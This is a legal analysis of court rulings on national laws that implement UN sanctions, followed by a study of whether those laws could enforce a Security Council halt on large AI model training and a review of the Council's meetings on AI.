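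Western governments are now looking for a way to monitor the sanctions without the Council. Business Standard's *Russia, China veto US proposal to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* describes one option, a monitoring team of interested governments like the one formed after Russia ended the UN's North Korea panel in 2024. *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026) reported on 1 October that Washington was pressing for a new body. Such a group could publish evidence of breaches, but it could not add names to the UN list.

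### Two versions of the law

By the end of 2026, whether UN sanctions on Iran applied to a company depended on where it was. In the EU, Britain, Japan and Turkey, governments had put the sanctions into domestic law. Russia and China regarded them as void, and China did not have to act to keep them out of its law.

Russia may have gone further and supplied Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026, in breach of Resolution 1929. A US ambassador made this claim, according to an editorial from VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. The accusation comes from an opposing government, and the panel that might have investigated it never met. Even if the claim is true, Russia can veto any Council response.

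The effect of the UN sanctions on trade is very hard to isolate. The United States had already been sanctioning Iran's oil and banks for years. In February 2026 American and Israeli forces began new strikes, and Iran then effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which Gulf oil is shipped, while the United States blockaded Iranian ports. Any fall in Iran's trade after September 2025 would be due much more to these events than to the UN list, which does not cover oil sales.

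Money continued to move through suspected Iranian networks after the UN sanctions returned. *Sanctions Update* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Steptoe dated 1 December, reports that the US Treasury had identified about $14.7 billion of activity potentially linked to Iranian "shadow banking", the exchange houses and front companies that move money outside ordinary channels. That total covers January 2025 to August 2026, so it includes almost nine months before the sanctions returned. The Treasury suspected that money moved from banks in mainland China, Singapore and Britain to banks in the United Arab Emirates. Three of these four places apply the restored sanctions or have laws that follow the UN list.

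On 23 November the US Treasury sanctioned 30 exchange houses, front companies and people said to have helped them. The UN committee, whose listings bind every member state, had not added any names to its Iran list since the sanctions returned.

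## What courts have accepted and struck down

National courts do not annul Security Council resolutions. People under sanctions sue over the domestic act that applies a resolution to them, such as an order, a regulation or an official's refusal, and since 2008 they have won several important cases. Courts have seldom objected to a government having a standing power to carry out Council decisions, but they have objected to how some governments have used it.

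### Did ministers have the power?

In *Her Majesty's Treasury v Mohammed Jabar Ahmed and others* (2010), five men living in Britain challenged two Treasury Orders in the UK Supreme Court. The Treasury had made the Orders under the 1946 Act's power to do what appears "necessary or expedient".

In August 2007 the UK Treasury froze the assets of three brothers from East London, British citizens whom the police had never arrested or charged over terrorism. It told each of them that it had reasonable grounds for suspecting that he was, or might be, someone who facilitated terrorism. It first said the information was too sensitive to share. In September it added that a man linked to al-Qaida had named two of the brothers as facilitators, and that two had travelled to Pakistan intending to deliver money and to train.

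The fourth man, Mohammed al-Ghabra, came under both Orders. Officials told him that the UN had listed him, and only later that Britain had requested it. The fifth, Hani Youssef, was an Egyptian whom the UN had listed in 2005 at the request of a government that refused to be identified. By 2009 the Foreign Secretary thought the listing was no longer appropriate and had asked the sanctions committee to remove him, but several other members would not agree. His family lived on his wife's welfare benefits. Until shortly before the hearing, she had to report every item of household spending, including her children's, to the Treasury.

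The first Order, on terrorism, implemented Resolution 1373, which covers people who commit, attempt or facilitate terrorist acts but does not name any. The Order, however, let the Treasury freeze the assets of anyone it reasonably suspected of such acts. All seven judges held that the Order went beyond the powers given by the 1946 Act.

Lord Hope, who gave the leading judgment, relied on the principle of legality. When Parliament gives ministers a power in general words, courts assume it did not mean to let them override basic rights unless it said so or the words necessarily imply it. Members of Parliament who want to remove a right must do so openly and take the political blame. On this reading, "necessary" can cover an interference with rights that the resolution makes unavoidable. "Expedient" lets ministers add useful provisions, but not ones that interfere with basic rights more than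 the resolution requires. The Council had not asked for the suspicion test, which made the Treasury's work easier.

The Act's history supported the same conclusion. In the 1946 debates, speakers talked about deterring aggressive states, and nobody mentioned freezing the money of people in Britain. Parliament had also created a separate freezing power in 2001, under which both Houses had to approve each order and orders lapsed after two years. The Treasury apparently preferred to use the Act, which did not have those limits.

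The second Order, on al-Qaida and the Taliban, covered anyone the sanctions committee designated. Lord Hope accepted that it did what the Council required, but six of the seven judges struck down that provision. Al-Ghabra and Youssef could ask a British court to review the Treasury's treatment of them, but the court could only confirm that their names were on the UN list, and no court anywhere could examine why they had been listed. Lord Hope thought the 1946 Act allowed some interference with property, but that a freeze this severe, with no time limit and no effective means of challenge, needed Parliament's express authority.

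Lord Brown dissented. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary, he thought the features that troubled his colleagues followed inevitably from the resolutions, so an Act of Parliament would have had the same defect. He was right that legislation alone would not help a listed man prove his innocence, but the majority's answer was that if Britain had to freeze people's assets without a hearing, Parliament should expressly authorise it.

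The UK government asked the Supreme Court to suspend its ruling against the Orders while the government prepared a replacement. The Court refused on 4 February 2010 because suspending the ruling could not make the Orders lawful. A suspension would have kept the money frozen only if banks wrongly believed they still had to hold it.

The Terrorist Asset-Freezing (Temporary Provisions) Act then became law on 10 February, two weeks after the main judgment, and treated the terrorism Orders as valid until the end of the year. A permanent Act followed in December. It required the Treasury to have a reasonable belief, rather than a suspicion, before imposing a lasting freeze, and it gave the person a right of appeal to a court. Neither Act restored the provision for UN-listed people, whose money the EU's al-Qaida regulation already froze.

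### Can a court review what the Council required?

In *Ahmed* the judges were interpreting a British statute, which Parliament could change. The EU's judges faced a harder question when Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, and Al Barakaat, a foundation in Sweden, challenged the EU regulation that had frozen their funds since 2001. The EU Council had the power to adopt the regulation, which listed them because the UN had.

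Kadi's challenge failed at first. In *Kadi v Council and Commission* (2005), the Court of First Instance held that it had no jurisdiction to review a regulation that merely carried out Security Council orders, except for breaches of *jus cogens*. These are the few rules of international law that no treaty can set aside, such as the ban on torture.

The argument for that position starts from Article 103 of the UN Charter, which gives the duty to carry out Council decisions priority over other treaties, including those on human rights. If each region's courts can test a freeze against their own standards, a listed person's assets may be frozen in some places but not others. A court that annuls the domestic measure also puts the state in breach of the Charter. In 2007 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, had accepted that Article 103 left no exception for the European Convention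 on Human Rights, in a case about a man detained by British forces in Iraq.

On appeal in September 2008, the European Court of Justice held in *Yassin Abdullah Kadi and Al Barakaat International Foundation v Council and Commission* that every EU measure must respect fundamental rights to be lawful, and that no international agreement can remove this condition. The Court said it was reviewing the EU regulation and had no jurisdiction over the Security Council resolution, so annulling the regulation would not challenge the resolution's primacy in international law.

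The European Court of Justice noted that the Charter leaves UN members free to choose how they put resolutions into their own law, so it does not require them to exempt the implementing act from judicial review. Even if the Charter ranked above ordinary EU legislation, it would rank below the EU's founding principles, which include fundamental rights.

Applying those rights, the Court accepted much of how the freeze operated. The EU did not have to warn Kadi or hear him before listing him, because he could have moved the money. Freezing the assets of people associated with al-Qaida was also not disproportionate in itself, particularly since national authorities could release money for food, rent and medicine. But the EU had to give him the grounds when it listed him or as soon as possible afterwards, and it never did. The Court also could not review the evidence against Kadi, because the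 EU Council maintained that no EU court could examine it.

Unlike the British judges, the Court kept the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure. An immediate annulment would have let both claimants empty their accounts, even though the case against them might still prove sound.

Isiksel (2016), in *Fundamental rights in the EU after Kadi and Al Barakaat*, interprets the *Kadi* judgment as civil disobedience, provoked by the Security Council's misapplication of the basic principles of the international order. This defence is more candid than the Court's distinction between the regulation and the resolution. When a resolution leaves no discretion, annulling the only measure that carries it out stops the state from complying, even if the judges say the resolution keeps its primacy in international law.

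The Article 103 argument also has awkward results. Al-Ghabra's lawyer pointed out in *Ahmed* that, if only *jus cogens* limits the Council, an order to execute convicted terrorists would override Europe's treaty ban on the death penalty. The UK Supreme Court left the European Court of Human Rights to decide whether the Convention allowed any exception.

### The evidence behind a name

Shortly after the 2008 judgment, the sanctions committee let the EU send Kadi a summary of its reasons for listing him, as Diritti Comparati's *Kadi II, or the happy ending of K's trial* (2013) recounts. He sent back comments and documents, and the Commission kept him on the EU's list. He sued again and won in the General Court, as the EU's lower court was by then called. The Commission, the EU Council and Britain appealed, and thirteen other member states backed them.

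The appeal concerned how closely judges may review a listing. The governments wanted judges to intervene only over an obvious error, because the decision was the Security Council's to make and the state that had proposed the name held the evidence. The European Court of Justice rejected this in July 2013. It held that the EU authority must examine the person's comments carefully and impartially, and ask the sanctions committee for more information if needed. If the person goes to court, the authority must show that at least one sufficient reason for the listing is well founded, and the person does not have to disprove it.

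Judges can see secret evidence and decide how much of it the person may know, for example through a summary. If the authority produces no evidence, they must decide on the material they have. The Commission had only the UN's summary. The General Court had treated its failure to disclose the underlying evidence as a breach in itself. The Court of Justice thought this was a mistake, because the Commission did not have that evidence. The lack of evidence still counted against the listing because it left the reasons unproved.

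The Court then went through the reasons one by one:

- Kadi had helped to found and run a charity, the Muwafaq Foundation, that was allegedly linked to al-Qaida. He said it did famine relief and had closed by 1998, and nobody produced evidence of the link.
- In 1992 he had hired a man with alleged ties to Usama bin Laden to run the charity's European offices. This might have justified listing him in 2002, but without further support it was too old to justify keeping him on the list in 2008.
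- He had owned firms in Albania that allegedly passed money to extremists. This was too vague to answer, because the summary did not say which firms, which extremists or when.

The summary also cited a statement that the charity had supported fighters in Bosnia, and Kadi's shares in a Bosnian bank where people might have planned an attack. The Court rejected all of these reasons. *The ECJ's judgment in Kadi II* (2013), a comment on the specialist legal site European Sanctions, suggests that by reviewing the facts, the Court may have gone further than the General Court towards reviewing the basis of the UN's decision.

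The UN lifted its restrictions on Kadi in 2012, before his court victory, according to FDD's *Europe's Top Court Rejects Sanctions Against Saudi Businessman* (2013), a notice from an American policy institute. His funds had been frozen for about eleven years when it did.

### The two Swiss cases at Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights applies the European Convention, so it could not rely on the EU's separate legal order. Instead, it looked for discretion that the resolutions left to states in implementing them.

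Youssef Nada, an elderly businessman, lived in Campione d'Italia, an Italian enclave of less than two square kilometres inside Switzerland. After the UN listed him in 2001, Switzerland applied the travel ban and withdrew his border-crossing permit. For several years he could not leave the enclave without special permission, even to see doctors or family. Swiss prosecutors closed their investigation of him in 2005 for lack of evidence, but Switzerland did not tell the sanctions committee until 2009, the year the UN removed his name. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court held that it could not review the listing except against *jus cogens*, the same position the EU's lower court had taken in 2005.

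In *Nada v. Switzerland* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that Switzerland had violated Nada's rights to private and family life and to an effective remedy. The Security Council resolutions allowed some exceptions to the travel ban, so Switzerland had limited latitude in applying it, and it had not shown that it had tried to adapt the ban to his situation. The court therefore did not have to decide whether the UN Charter took precedence over the European Convention on Human Rights.

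The UN listed Khalaf Al-Dulimi in 2004 as a former head of finance for Saddam Hussein's secret services, together with a Panamanian company he managed. Resolution 1483 required states to freeze the assets of those listed and immediately transfer the assets to a development fund for Iraq. When Switzerland moved to confiscate his assets, the Federal Supreme Court checked only that he and the company were on the list.

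In *Al-Dulimi and Montana Management Inc. v. Switzerland* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights held by 15 votes to two that the Swiss courts had breached Al-Dulimi's right to a fair hearing by refusing to review his listing. It reasoned that unless a resolution clearly excludes review by courts, states must read it as allowing enough scrutiny to prevent an arbitrary listing. Switzerland could therefore have met both obligations, so Article 103 of the UN Charter did not apply.

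This is a generous reading of a resolution that demanded immediate transfer. The Council presumably wanted the money moved without each country reopening the question of who had served Saddam Hussein. An advantage of the reading is that the Council could still expressly exclude judicial review, if its members were willing to defend that in public. The test is also easier for governments to meet than the one in Kadi's second case, because a Swiss court has to rule out arbitrariness, while an EU court must find at least one reason for the listing proved.

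### Laws that follow the UN list

Automatic adoption makes the problem in *Ahmed* worse, because no domestic official makes a decision that the sanctioned person can challenge. The al-Qaida provision that Britain's Supreme Court struck down worked this way, and so did the Canadian regulations that applied to Abousfian Abdelrazik.

Abdelrazik, a Canadian citizen, was stranded in Sudan after the UN listed him. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary of the case, the ban on giving assets to a listed person was an obstacle to helping him return because it covered buying him an airline ticket. In 2009 Justice Zinn of Canada's Federal Court held that the government had breached his constitutional right to enter Canada and ordered it to act immediately to bring him back. He called the UN committee's procedure a denial of basic legal remedies. He wrote that "the accuser is also the judge", since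 a state that proposes a name can also sit on the committee that decides whether to remove it.

The order brought Abdelrazik home, but it did not strike down the regulations or take him off the list. Canada could follow the UN list as long as it did not use the list to keep a citizen out of the country. Lord Hope warned against drawing firm conclusions from the case, because the Canadian judge did not have to apply an international human rights treaty such as the European Convention.

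Youssef, the Egyptian in *Ahmed*, went on litigating. In 2016 the Supreme Court rejected his claim that the Foreign Secretary had acted unlawfully in 2005 by allowing his listing when other governments' evidence against him might have come from torture. In 2021 the High Court rejected his challenge to the regulations that now adopt the UN's al-Qaida list. He could no longer win, as he had in 2010, by arguing that ministers had relied on general words, because the 2018 Act expressly requires regulations of this kind to cover everyone the UN has named. The Act also provides for review of a minister's refusal to seek a delisting, which gave him more protection than he had in 2010, though the review is not a trial of the committee's reasons.

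### Deference in American courts

American judges have been more willing to accept freezes, partly because they have a domestic decision to review. The Treasury keeps its own file of evidence, so a court does not have to examine the UN's.

In December 2001, the Treasury blocked the assets of the Global Relief Foundation, an Islamic charity in Illinois, while still investigating it. The charity argued that IEEPA, the emergency powers statute, did not apply to its assets because the statute covers foreign property and the charity was an American corporation. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), a federal appeals court in Chicago held that foreigners could have an interest in the charity's property even if an American corporation held legal title. The court also held that the Constitution did not require a hearing before the freeze, and that judges could consider classified evidence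 the charity never saw.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, was more critical in *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Department of the Treasury* (2012). The Treasury had frozen the assets of a charity in Oregon in 2004. For years it told the charity only one of its three reasons, and it used secret evidence without offering an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with security clearance see the file. The judges held that both failures violated due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure, and that the Treasury should have obtained a warrant before blocking the assets. But the charity stayed on the list because the judges found enough evidence to support the listing and concluded that the procedural failures had not affected it.

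In 2009, a district court in Ohio found that the Treasury needed a warrant to block the assets of a charity called KindHearts while investigating the group. The UK Supreme Court said this was apparently the first successful challenge of its kind in the United States.

Kadi's case shows how far the US and EU systems differ. In March 2012 a federal judge in Washington upheld the Treasury's listing of him, 16 months before he won for the second time in the EU. The two files were not identical, but the main difference was the standard of review. American judges ask whether the agency's record contains enough evidence to support its conclusion, and they normally leave the weighing of that evidence to the agency.

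### Studies and sites closed to Iranians

One aim of Resolution 1737 was to prevent the specialised teaching of Iranian nationals in disciplines that would help Iran's sensitive nuclear work or its missile programme. In 2008 the Netherlands barred Iranian nationals from some of its nuclear sites and some specialised university courses unless a minister granted an exemption. Because the rule was based on nationality, it also applied to dual Dutch-Iranian nationals.

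A group of people affected by a Dutch rule that shut Iranians out of sensitive courses sued and won in two courts, and the Dutch Supreme Court dismissed the state's appeal in December 2012. The state had argued that it was carrying out a Security Council resolution, which prevailed over the treaty ban on discrimination. The court held that the resolution let states choose how to prevent the teaching it targeted, so that choice had to respect equal treatment. It found that the state had not adequately justified excluding people simply for being Iranian. Requiring everyone to obtain clearance for the sensitive courses, regardless of nationality, would have been much easier to defend.

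The ruling does not settle whether Switzerland's 2016 rule against North Korean students is lawful. Resolution 2270, which that rule implements, itself singles out North Korean nationals and lists subjects of study, including advanced computer simulation. A Swiss court would therefore have less room than the Dutch judges had to say that the government could have chosen another method.

### The Ombudsperson

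The Council responded to these challenges with procedural reforms. In 2006 it created the Focal Point, an office in the UN Secretariat to which listed people could send a request for removal. In 2008 the European Court of Justice found the procedure inadequate because it was still essentially diplomatic, every committee member had a veto, and the committee did not have to give the person its evidence or explain a refusal.

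In December 2009, weeks before the judgment in *Ahmed*, Resolution 1904 created an Ombudsperson for the al-Qaida list, an independent official who gathers information from governments, hears the listed person and reports to the committee. Resolution 1989 strengthened the office in 2011. One government can no longer block, inside the committee, a removal the Ombudsperson recommends, because the name comes off 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report unless every member agrees to keep it or one of them refers the matter to the Security Council.

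Governments told the European Court of Justice that this was a decisive change and that the UN had removed many names. Kadi's lawyers answered that the recommendations were not binding, that a permanent member could veto a removal once the matter reached the Council, and that the Ombudsperson could not compel states to hand over secret evidence. The applicant might not learn which state had proposed his name. In 2013 the Court agreed that the UN's procedures still fell short of effective judicial protection. The judges considered that a proper remedy includes a ruling that the listing was unlawful from the start, which can help restore a person's reputation, whereas the Ombudsperson can only recommend that the listing end.

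Kadi left the UN list through this procedure, so it can remove people from the list when the courts could not. But it covers only the ISIL and al-Qaida list. Someone on the restored Iran list has no independent reviewer and depends on the deadlocked Iran committee.

### Which measures survived

Courts have mostly left in place general powers to implement Security Council decisions. The British judges did not strike down section 1 of the 1946 Act, and the EU's judges confirmed that the EU Council could impose the freeze. The courts that heard Abdelrazik's case and the American charities' cases left the underlying statutes in force. In *Diggs v. Shultz*, nobody doubted that section 5 of the UN Participation Act could support the Rhodesia sanctions that Congress had overridden.

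Courts have also mostly upheld bans on trade and transport. In 1993, under an EU regulation implementing UN sanctions, Ireland impounded an aircraft that a Turkish company, Bosphorus Airways, had leased from Yugoslavia's national airline. Although the company had done nothing wrong, the European Court of Justice upheld the seizure in 1996, and the Strasbourg court found no breach of the company's property rights in 2005. In Kadi's first case, the European Court of Justice repeated that aims as important as those of the sanctions can justify substantial losses, even for people who bear no responsibility for the situation.

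Freezes on named people have been most vulnerable to legal challenge when the person received no reasons, could not see or answer the evidence, and had no court that could examine it. This was true of Kadi's first case, the British al-Qaida provision and Al-Dulimi's case. In the cases where the point arose, judges in Europe and the United States accepted that notice could come after the freeze, because a warning beforehand would defeat it.

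In two of these cases, courts struck down measures because of what governments had added to a resolution, even though the rules were published and open to appeal. By the time the Supreme Court decided *Ahmed*, a 2008 statute had given people under the terrorism Order a way to challenge the Treasury in court, and Lord Hope treated the objection about access to a court as met. The Court struck down the Order because ministers had gone further than the Council without clear authority from Parliament. The Dutch rule on Iranians froze no assets and was not secret, but it was struck down because the government had chosen a discriminatory method that the resolution did not require.

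*Global Relief* is the clearest exception. The court upheld a freeze on a charity's funds even though the Treasury had given no prior notice, relied on secret evidence and not finished its investigation. *Al Haramain* limits that result but does not reverse it, since the listing survived despite the Treasury's breach of the rules on notice. When a government has its own evidence and judges are inclined to trust it, courts can uphold many measures that would fail in the EU courts in Luxembourg.

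Long or open-ended restrictions were also harder for governments to defend. Lord Hope objected to a freeze that had no end date, and Nada's confinement became harder to justify with each year after the prosecutors dropped their case.

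## Whether existing sanctions laws could carry an AI halt

Suppose the Security Council, citing Article 41, decided that every state must prevent anyone on its territory from training an AI model above a stated size. Developers train a model by feeding it huge amounts of data, which gives it its abilities, and the largest models need many thousands of chips in data centres. No court has considered such a measure, so how far existing sanctions laws could implement it has to be judged mostly from their wording, though rulings on asset freezes, embargoes and tariffs give some guidance.

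### An American company training at home

The resolution would probably meet the first condition of section 5 of the UN Participation Act, because the Council would have decided on a measure under Article 41. A developer's lawyers might object that the Act (in the copy on OFAC's site) covers measures "to be employed to give effect to" the Council's decisions, whereas a halt is the decision itself. That objection would be weak if the resolution described the national bans as Article 41 measures.

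It is harder to say whether Section 5 reaches a company in Texas that trains a model on its own chips, with American staff and American money. The section covers economic relations and communications between foreigners and the United States, "or involving any property subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". On the narrow reading, those last words add only dealings that foreigners conduct through American assets, so the President could not restrict the Texan company under it.

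He could still forbid foreign investors to fund the training, bar the company from hiring foreign nationals for it, and stop imports of chips, most of which come from Taiwan. But a company that already had its chips and money could continue training.

On the broad reading, "or involving" is an alternative to "between", so the Act covers any economic relation that involves American property, including data centres in the United States, whoever the parties are. The Act's purpose also supports this reading, because Congress wanted the United States to be able to carry out Council decisions, and the President could not carry out an AI halt without stopping companies at home.

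Even then, the words "economic relations" may not cover a firm that runs its own software on its own machines, because such a firm has no obvious economic relation with anyone. The President could forbid a cloud provider to rent out computing power for training, or a utility to sell electricity for it, so a developer that rents chips would be easier to stop than one that owns them.

A court would probably choose the narrow reading. American property is involved in almost every dealing between Americans and foreigners, so the broad reading would make the long passage about foreign countries nearly redundant. It would also mean that in 1945 Congress gave the President power over most of the domestic economy whenever the Council acted under Article 41. In the tariff case, three Supreme Court justices wanted clear words from Congress for powers of that size. The orders on Rhodesia, Rwanda and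 Sierra Leone are not precedents for a purely domestic ban.

Section 5 also covers communications, in words that Congress copied from Article 41. According to Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), a 2011 paper for the UN's disarmament research institute found some textual support in Article 41 for measures against digital networks. If that reading is right, the President could probably cut an American developer's connection to a data centre abroad. Doing so would not halt a company whose engineers and chips were in the same country.

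IEEPA fits even less well, because it covers only threats that come wholly or substantially from abroad. Under govinfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, the President's powers "may not be exercised for any other purpose" than dealing with the declared threat. Donald Trump told the UN in September 2026 that the United States was leading China in AI "by a lot". A President who said that would have difficulty explaining why the danger from training was mainly foreign.

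IEEPA also requires a foreign interest in the property concerned. The appeals court in *Global Relief* found such an interest in the assets of an American charity, so an AI developer's foreign shareholders might satisfy the requirement. But this would extend a ruling about suspected terrorist finance far beyond its facts.

If the President did nothing, nobody could make him act. The D.C. Circuit refused to enforce the Namibia resolution for private citizens, and its reasoning would very likely apply to a halt as well.

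The American government can restrict its own AI companies without a Security Council decision, as it did in June 2026. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic took two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline to comply with a government directive, although the company disputed that the security concern behind the directive justified this. These were finished models, whose withdrawal is easy to see from outside, whereas a training run is much less visible.

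### Broader powers in Britain, Canada and Australia

The wording of British law would give ministers far less trouble. Section 8 of the 2018 Act lets them impose any prohibition they consider appropriate for complying with a UN obligation, and the prohibition need not involve a foreign party. A regulation banning anyone in the United Kingdom from training a model above a set size would appear to fall within the Act, and it could take effect without a vote in Parliament.

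The best argument against using the 2018 Act for an AI halt is that the word "sanctions" suggests a target. A developer could also cite Lord Hope's point in *Ahmed* that nobody mentioned measures against people in Britain when the 1946 Act was debated. But the 2018 Act defines a UN obligation without referring to a target, and a ban that copied the resolution would go no further than the Council had. Rules that let officials search data centres or read a company's research records would be more open to challenge under *Ahmed* if the resolution did not provide for them.

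The Canadian cabinet has a similar power to do what appears "necessary or expedient" to apply an Article 41 measure. Abdelrazik's case shows that regulations made under this power apply to Canadians at home, and that constitutional rights limit how the government uses them. The New Zealand and Singapore Acts also contain the phrase "necessary or expedient".

Australia's law has the most convenient wording for an AI halt, because its regulations can give effect to any binding Chapter VII decision, whether or not the halt would count as an Article 41 measure.

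These conclusions rest on the statutes' wording. The powers they describe are discretionary, so none of these countries would have a ban until someone had drafted and signed it. The formulas that automatically bind a British or Singaporean bank when the UN lists a new name do not cover activities.

### Europe and Japan

Article 215 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union is a poor basis for a general ban on AI training inside Europe, because it deals with foreign countries and particular targets. Article 352, a more general clause, could in principle support a halt, but it requires the agreement of all member governments and the consent of the European Parliament. The EU once used an earlier version of this clause as an additional legal basis for sanctions on al-Qaida.

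The member states would meanwhile have to rely on their own laws. Sweden looks best placed, because its government can implement a Security Council decision by decree and ask the Riksdag to approve it afterwards. Most other member states would probably need a new statute.

Switzerland's automatic clause covers only the names on sanctions lists, so it could not impose an AI halt by itself. The Embargo Act lets the Federal Council restrict trade, payments and scientific or technological exchange, but a company training a model for its own use is not exchanging anything. To stop such training, the Federal Council might have to use the constitutional article it relied on before 2003, which allows temporary ordinances to protect the country's interests.

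The Council could force an AI halt by putting every large AI developer on a UN sanctions list. British and Swiss law would then freeze their assets at once, and a company that couldn't pay for electricity or staff would soon have to stop training. It would also have to stop everything else it did, including services the Council did not want to ban.

Japan's foreign exchange law has the same gap as Article 215, so Japan needed a separate 2014 statute to cover terrorists' dealings inside the country.

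### Where China's route would stand

On paper, China's Foreign Relations Law is one of the broadest of these laws, because Article 35 does not mention foreign targets or lists of names. The Foreign Ministry could therefore issue a notice telling Chinese developers to stop training, and their regulators could enforce it with their existing powers.

Implementation would depend on the notice. Because China can veto Council resolutions, the Council could adopt a halt only if Beijing at least tolerated it. That tolerance would not guarantee prompt action, as Hong Kong's delays in implementing sanctions on North Korea show.

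Hong Kong's Ordinance covers sanctions against places and, since 2018, against people. A worldwide ban on an activity targets neither, so Hong Kong might have to amend the Ordinance before the Chief Executive could make a regulation to enforce the ban.

### Restricting a target and restricting oneself

These gaps have a common cause. Sanctions laws restrict domestic companies, such as banks and exporters, only in their dealings with a target, and the aim is to make the target give way. An AI halt would have no such target. Each government would have to stop its own companies from doing something they had strong commercial reasons to continue, and the countries with the leading developers would have the most to lose.

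In 1971 Congress passed the Byrd Amendment, which broke the UN embargo on Rhodesia to protect the steel industry's supply of chrome ore. This gives some idea of the pressure an AI halt would create. A halt would cost American AI companies far more than the loss of chrome cost the steelmakers.

Sanctions rules sometimes govern conduct at home as well as abroad. Switzerland has kept North Korean students out of certain courses, and the Netherlands barred Iranians from courses and nuclear sites until its Supreme Court found the rule discriminatory. But both rules still singled people out by their connection to a sanctioned state.

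From 2006, Security Council resolutions required Iran to suspend uranium enrichment. Other countries' sanctions laws implemented the supporting measures, such as asset freezes and bans on selling nuclear equipment, but only Iran could carry out the suspension itself, and it went on enriching. Under a global AI halt, every country with a large AI developer would likewise have to stop activity within its own borders, although most would presumably be more willing to comply.

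The Council has also imposed general duties on all states, though its authority to do so was once in serious doubt. *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program*, an older study that discusses the special inspection rules the Council imposed on Iraq, calls it very reasonable to argue that the Council cannot make binding rules unconnected to a specific case it has dealt with.

The best legal precedents for an AI halt are Security Council resolutions 1373 and 1540, because they ordered governments to regulate people under their own authority. Resolution 1373, adopted in September 2001, required every state to make the financing of terrorism a crime. Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, required every state to adopt and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors, meaning people and groups that do not act for a government, to make, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It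 also required states to control the materials that go into those weapons. The Council adopted both resolutions unanimously under Chapter VII of the UN Charter.

Resolutions 1373 and 1540 both needed new national laws in many countries. A general power to apply sanctions does not supply a definition of the crime, a licensing system for laboratories or a body of inspectors. Resolution 1540 told states to legislate "in accordance with their national procedures", which allows for the time parliaments need to pass laws. The Council has extended the committee that monitors its implementation until 2032, 28 years after adopting the resolution. Britain tried to implement the asset freeze in Resolution 1373 under its 1946 Act, but lost in *Ahmed*.

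Governments also had an easier decision in 2001 and 2004 than they would have over AI. Hardly any had an interest in protecting terrorist financiers, and Resolution 1540 left the nuclear powers' own arsenals alone. A halt on training would apply first to companies in the United States and China, and both countries have a veto.

### Could AI be a "threat to the peace"?

Before ordering a halt, the Council would have to make a finding under Article 39, most plausibly of a threat to the peace. Security Council Report describes this as a political judgement more than a legal one, so the Council has wide discretion. The Charter does not mention particular technologies, and the Council has already looked beyond armed conflict. In 2014 it found that the extent of the Ebola outbreak in Africa was a threat to international peace and security. It was more cautious about COVID-19 in 2020, calling it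 "likely to endanger" peace, a phrase from the Charter's chapter on settling disputes.

Ebola was already killing people when the Council acted, whereas the worst dangers of a large training run lie in the future. Resolution 1540 is the more useful precedent because it treated the spread of weapons of mass destruction as a threat without waiting for a particular attack. The Council also has a practical reason to act early, according to Security Council Report, because the risks of a new technology may become obvious only after people are using it widely, when they are harder to contain.

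Scholars have done little work on the question. *Aware but Unwired*, a September 2026 study from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, lists five gaps in how the Council handles AI, including that the meaning of AI for Article 39 remains "underdeveloped". Governments have also been reluctant to invoke the article. Security Council Report reviewed letters in which states complained to the Council about cyberattacks and found that few cited Article 39, even when they described serious damage.

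The Security Council could probably lawfully find that AI training threatens the peace, but a resolution would still need nine votes and no veto.

### What the Council has done on AI

The Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, under a British presidency. China warned that the technology should not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people. The United States convened a briefing in December 2024, and South Korea convened the first open debate in September 2025. The United Nations' *10005th Meeting (PM)* summarises that debate, in which Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, said "super-powerful AI" was about to flood people's lives. Members also met informally in December 2023 and April 2025.

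The Security Council's meetings on AI in July 2023, December 2024 and April 2025 were discussions that gave states nothing to implement. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) marks each "No voting". According to Security Council Report, by March 2026 the Council had adopted only one text specifically on technology, a presidential statement of October 2024. In the statement, drafted by Switzerland, members promised to take scientific advances into account more systematically. In October 2026, according to UA.News' *UN Security Council adopts resolution on digital threats to children in conflicts*, the Council unanimously adopted a resolution on the use of digital technologies to harm children in armed conflicts. It urges states to comply better with existing law but does not order anyone to stop developing a technology.

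The most prominent meeting so far was the briefing of 23 September 2026, chaired by the French foreign minister. *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*, a Reuters report in the Times of Israel, describes speeches by Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei told members that badly managed AI could be a risk "to humanity as a whole". Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's new scientific panel on AI, came close to the language of Article 39 when he called the dangers "real and imminent" and said no member could contain them alone.

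Nobody appears to have proposed using the article. *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that Amodei asked for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better verification and international reporting of serious incidents, but it lists no request for a halt.

The permanent members were divided. France called for an international framework, and China called for stronger regulation, emergency mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. Ed Miliband, speaking for Britain, said governments could not leave it to technology companies to protect the public. The United States opposed a global regulator, and its representative, Michael Kratsios, wanted cooperation to focus on sharing best practices. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control"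 AI.

An American veto is therefore the most likely obstacle, and a Russian one is almost as easy to imagine. Russia has questioned whether the Council should take up AI as a general subject. In December 2024, it and North Korea cast the only two votes against a non-binding General Assembly resolution on military AI, which 159 states supported. The Center on International Cooperation found that the permanent members do not agree enough to create even a new committee or agenda item on AI. China prefers rules, but that does not mean it would vote to stop its own developers.

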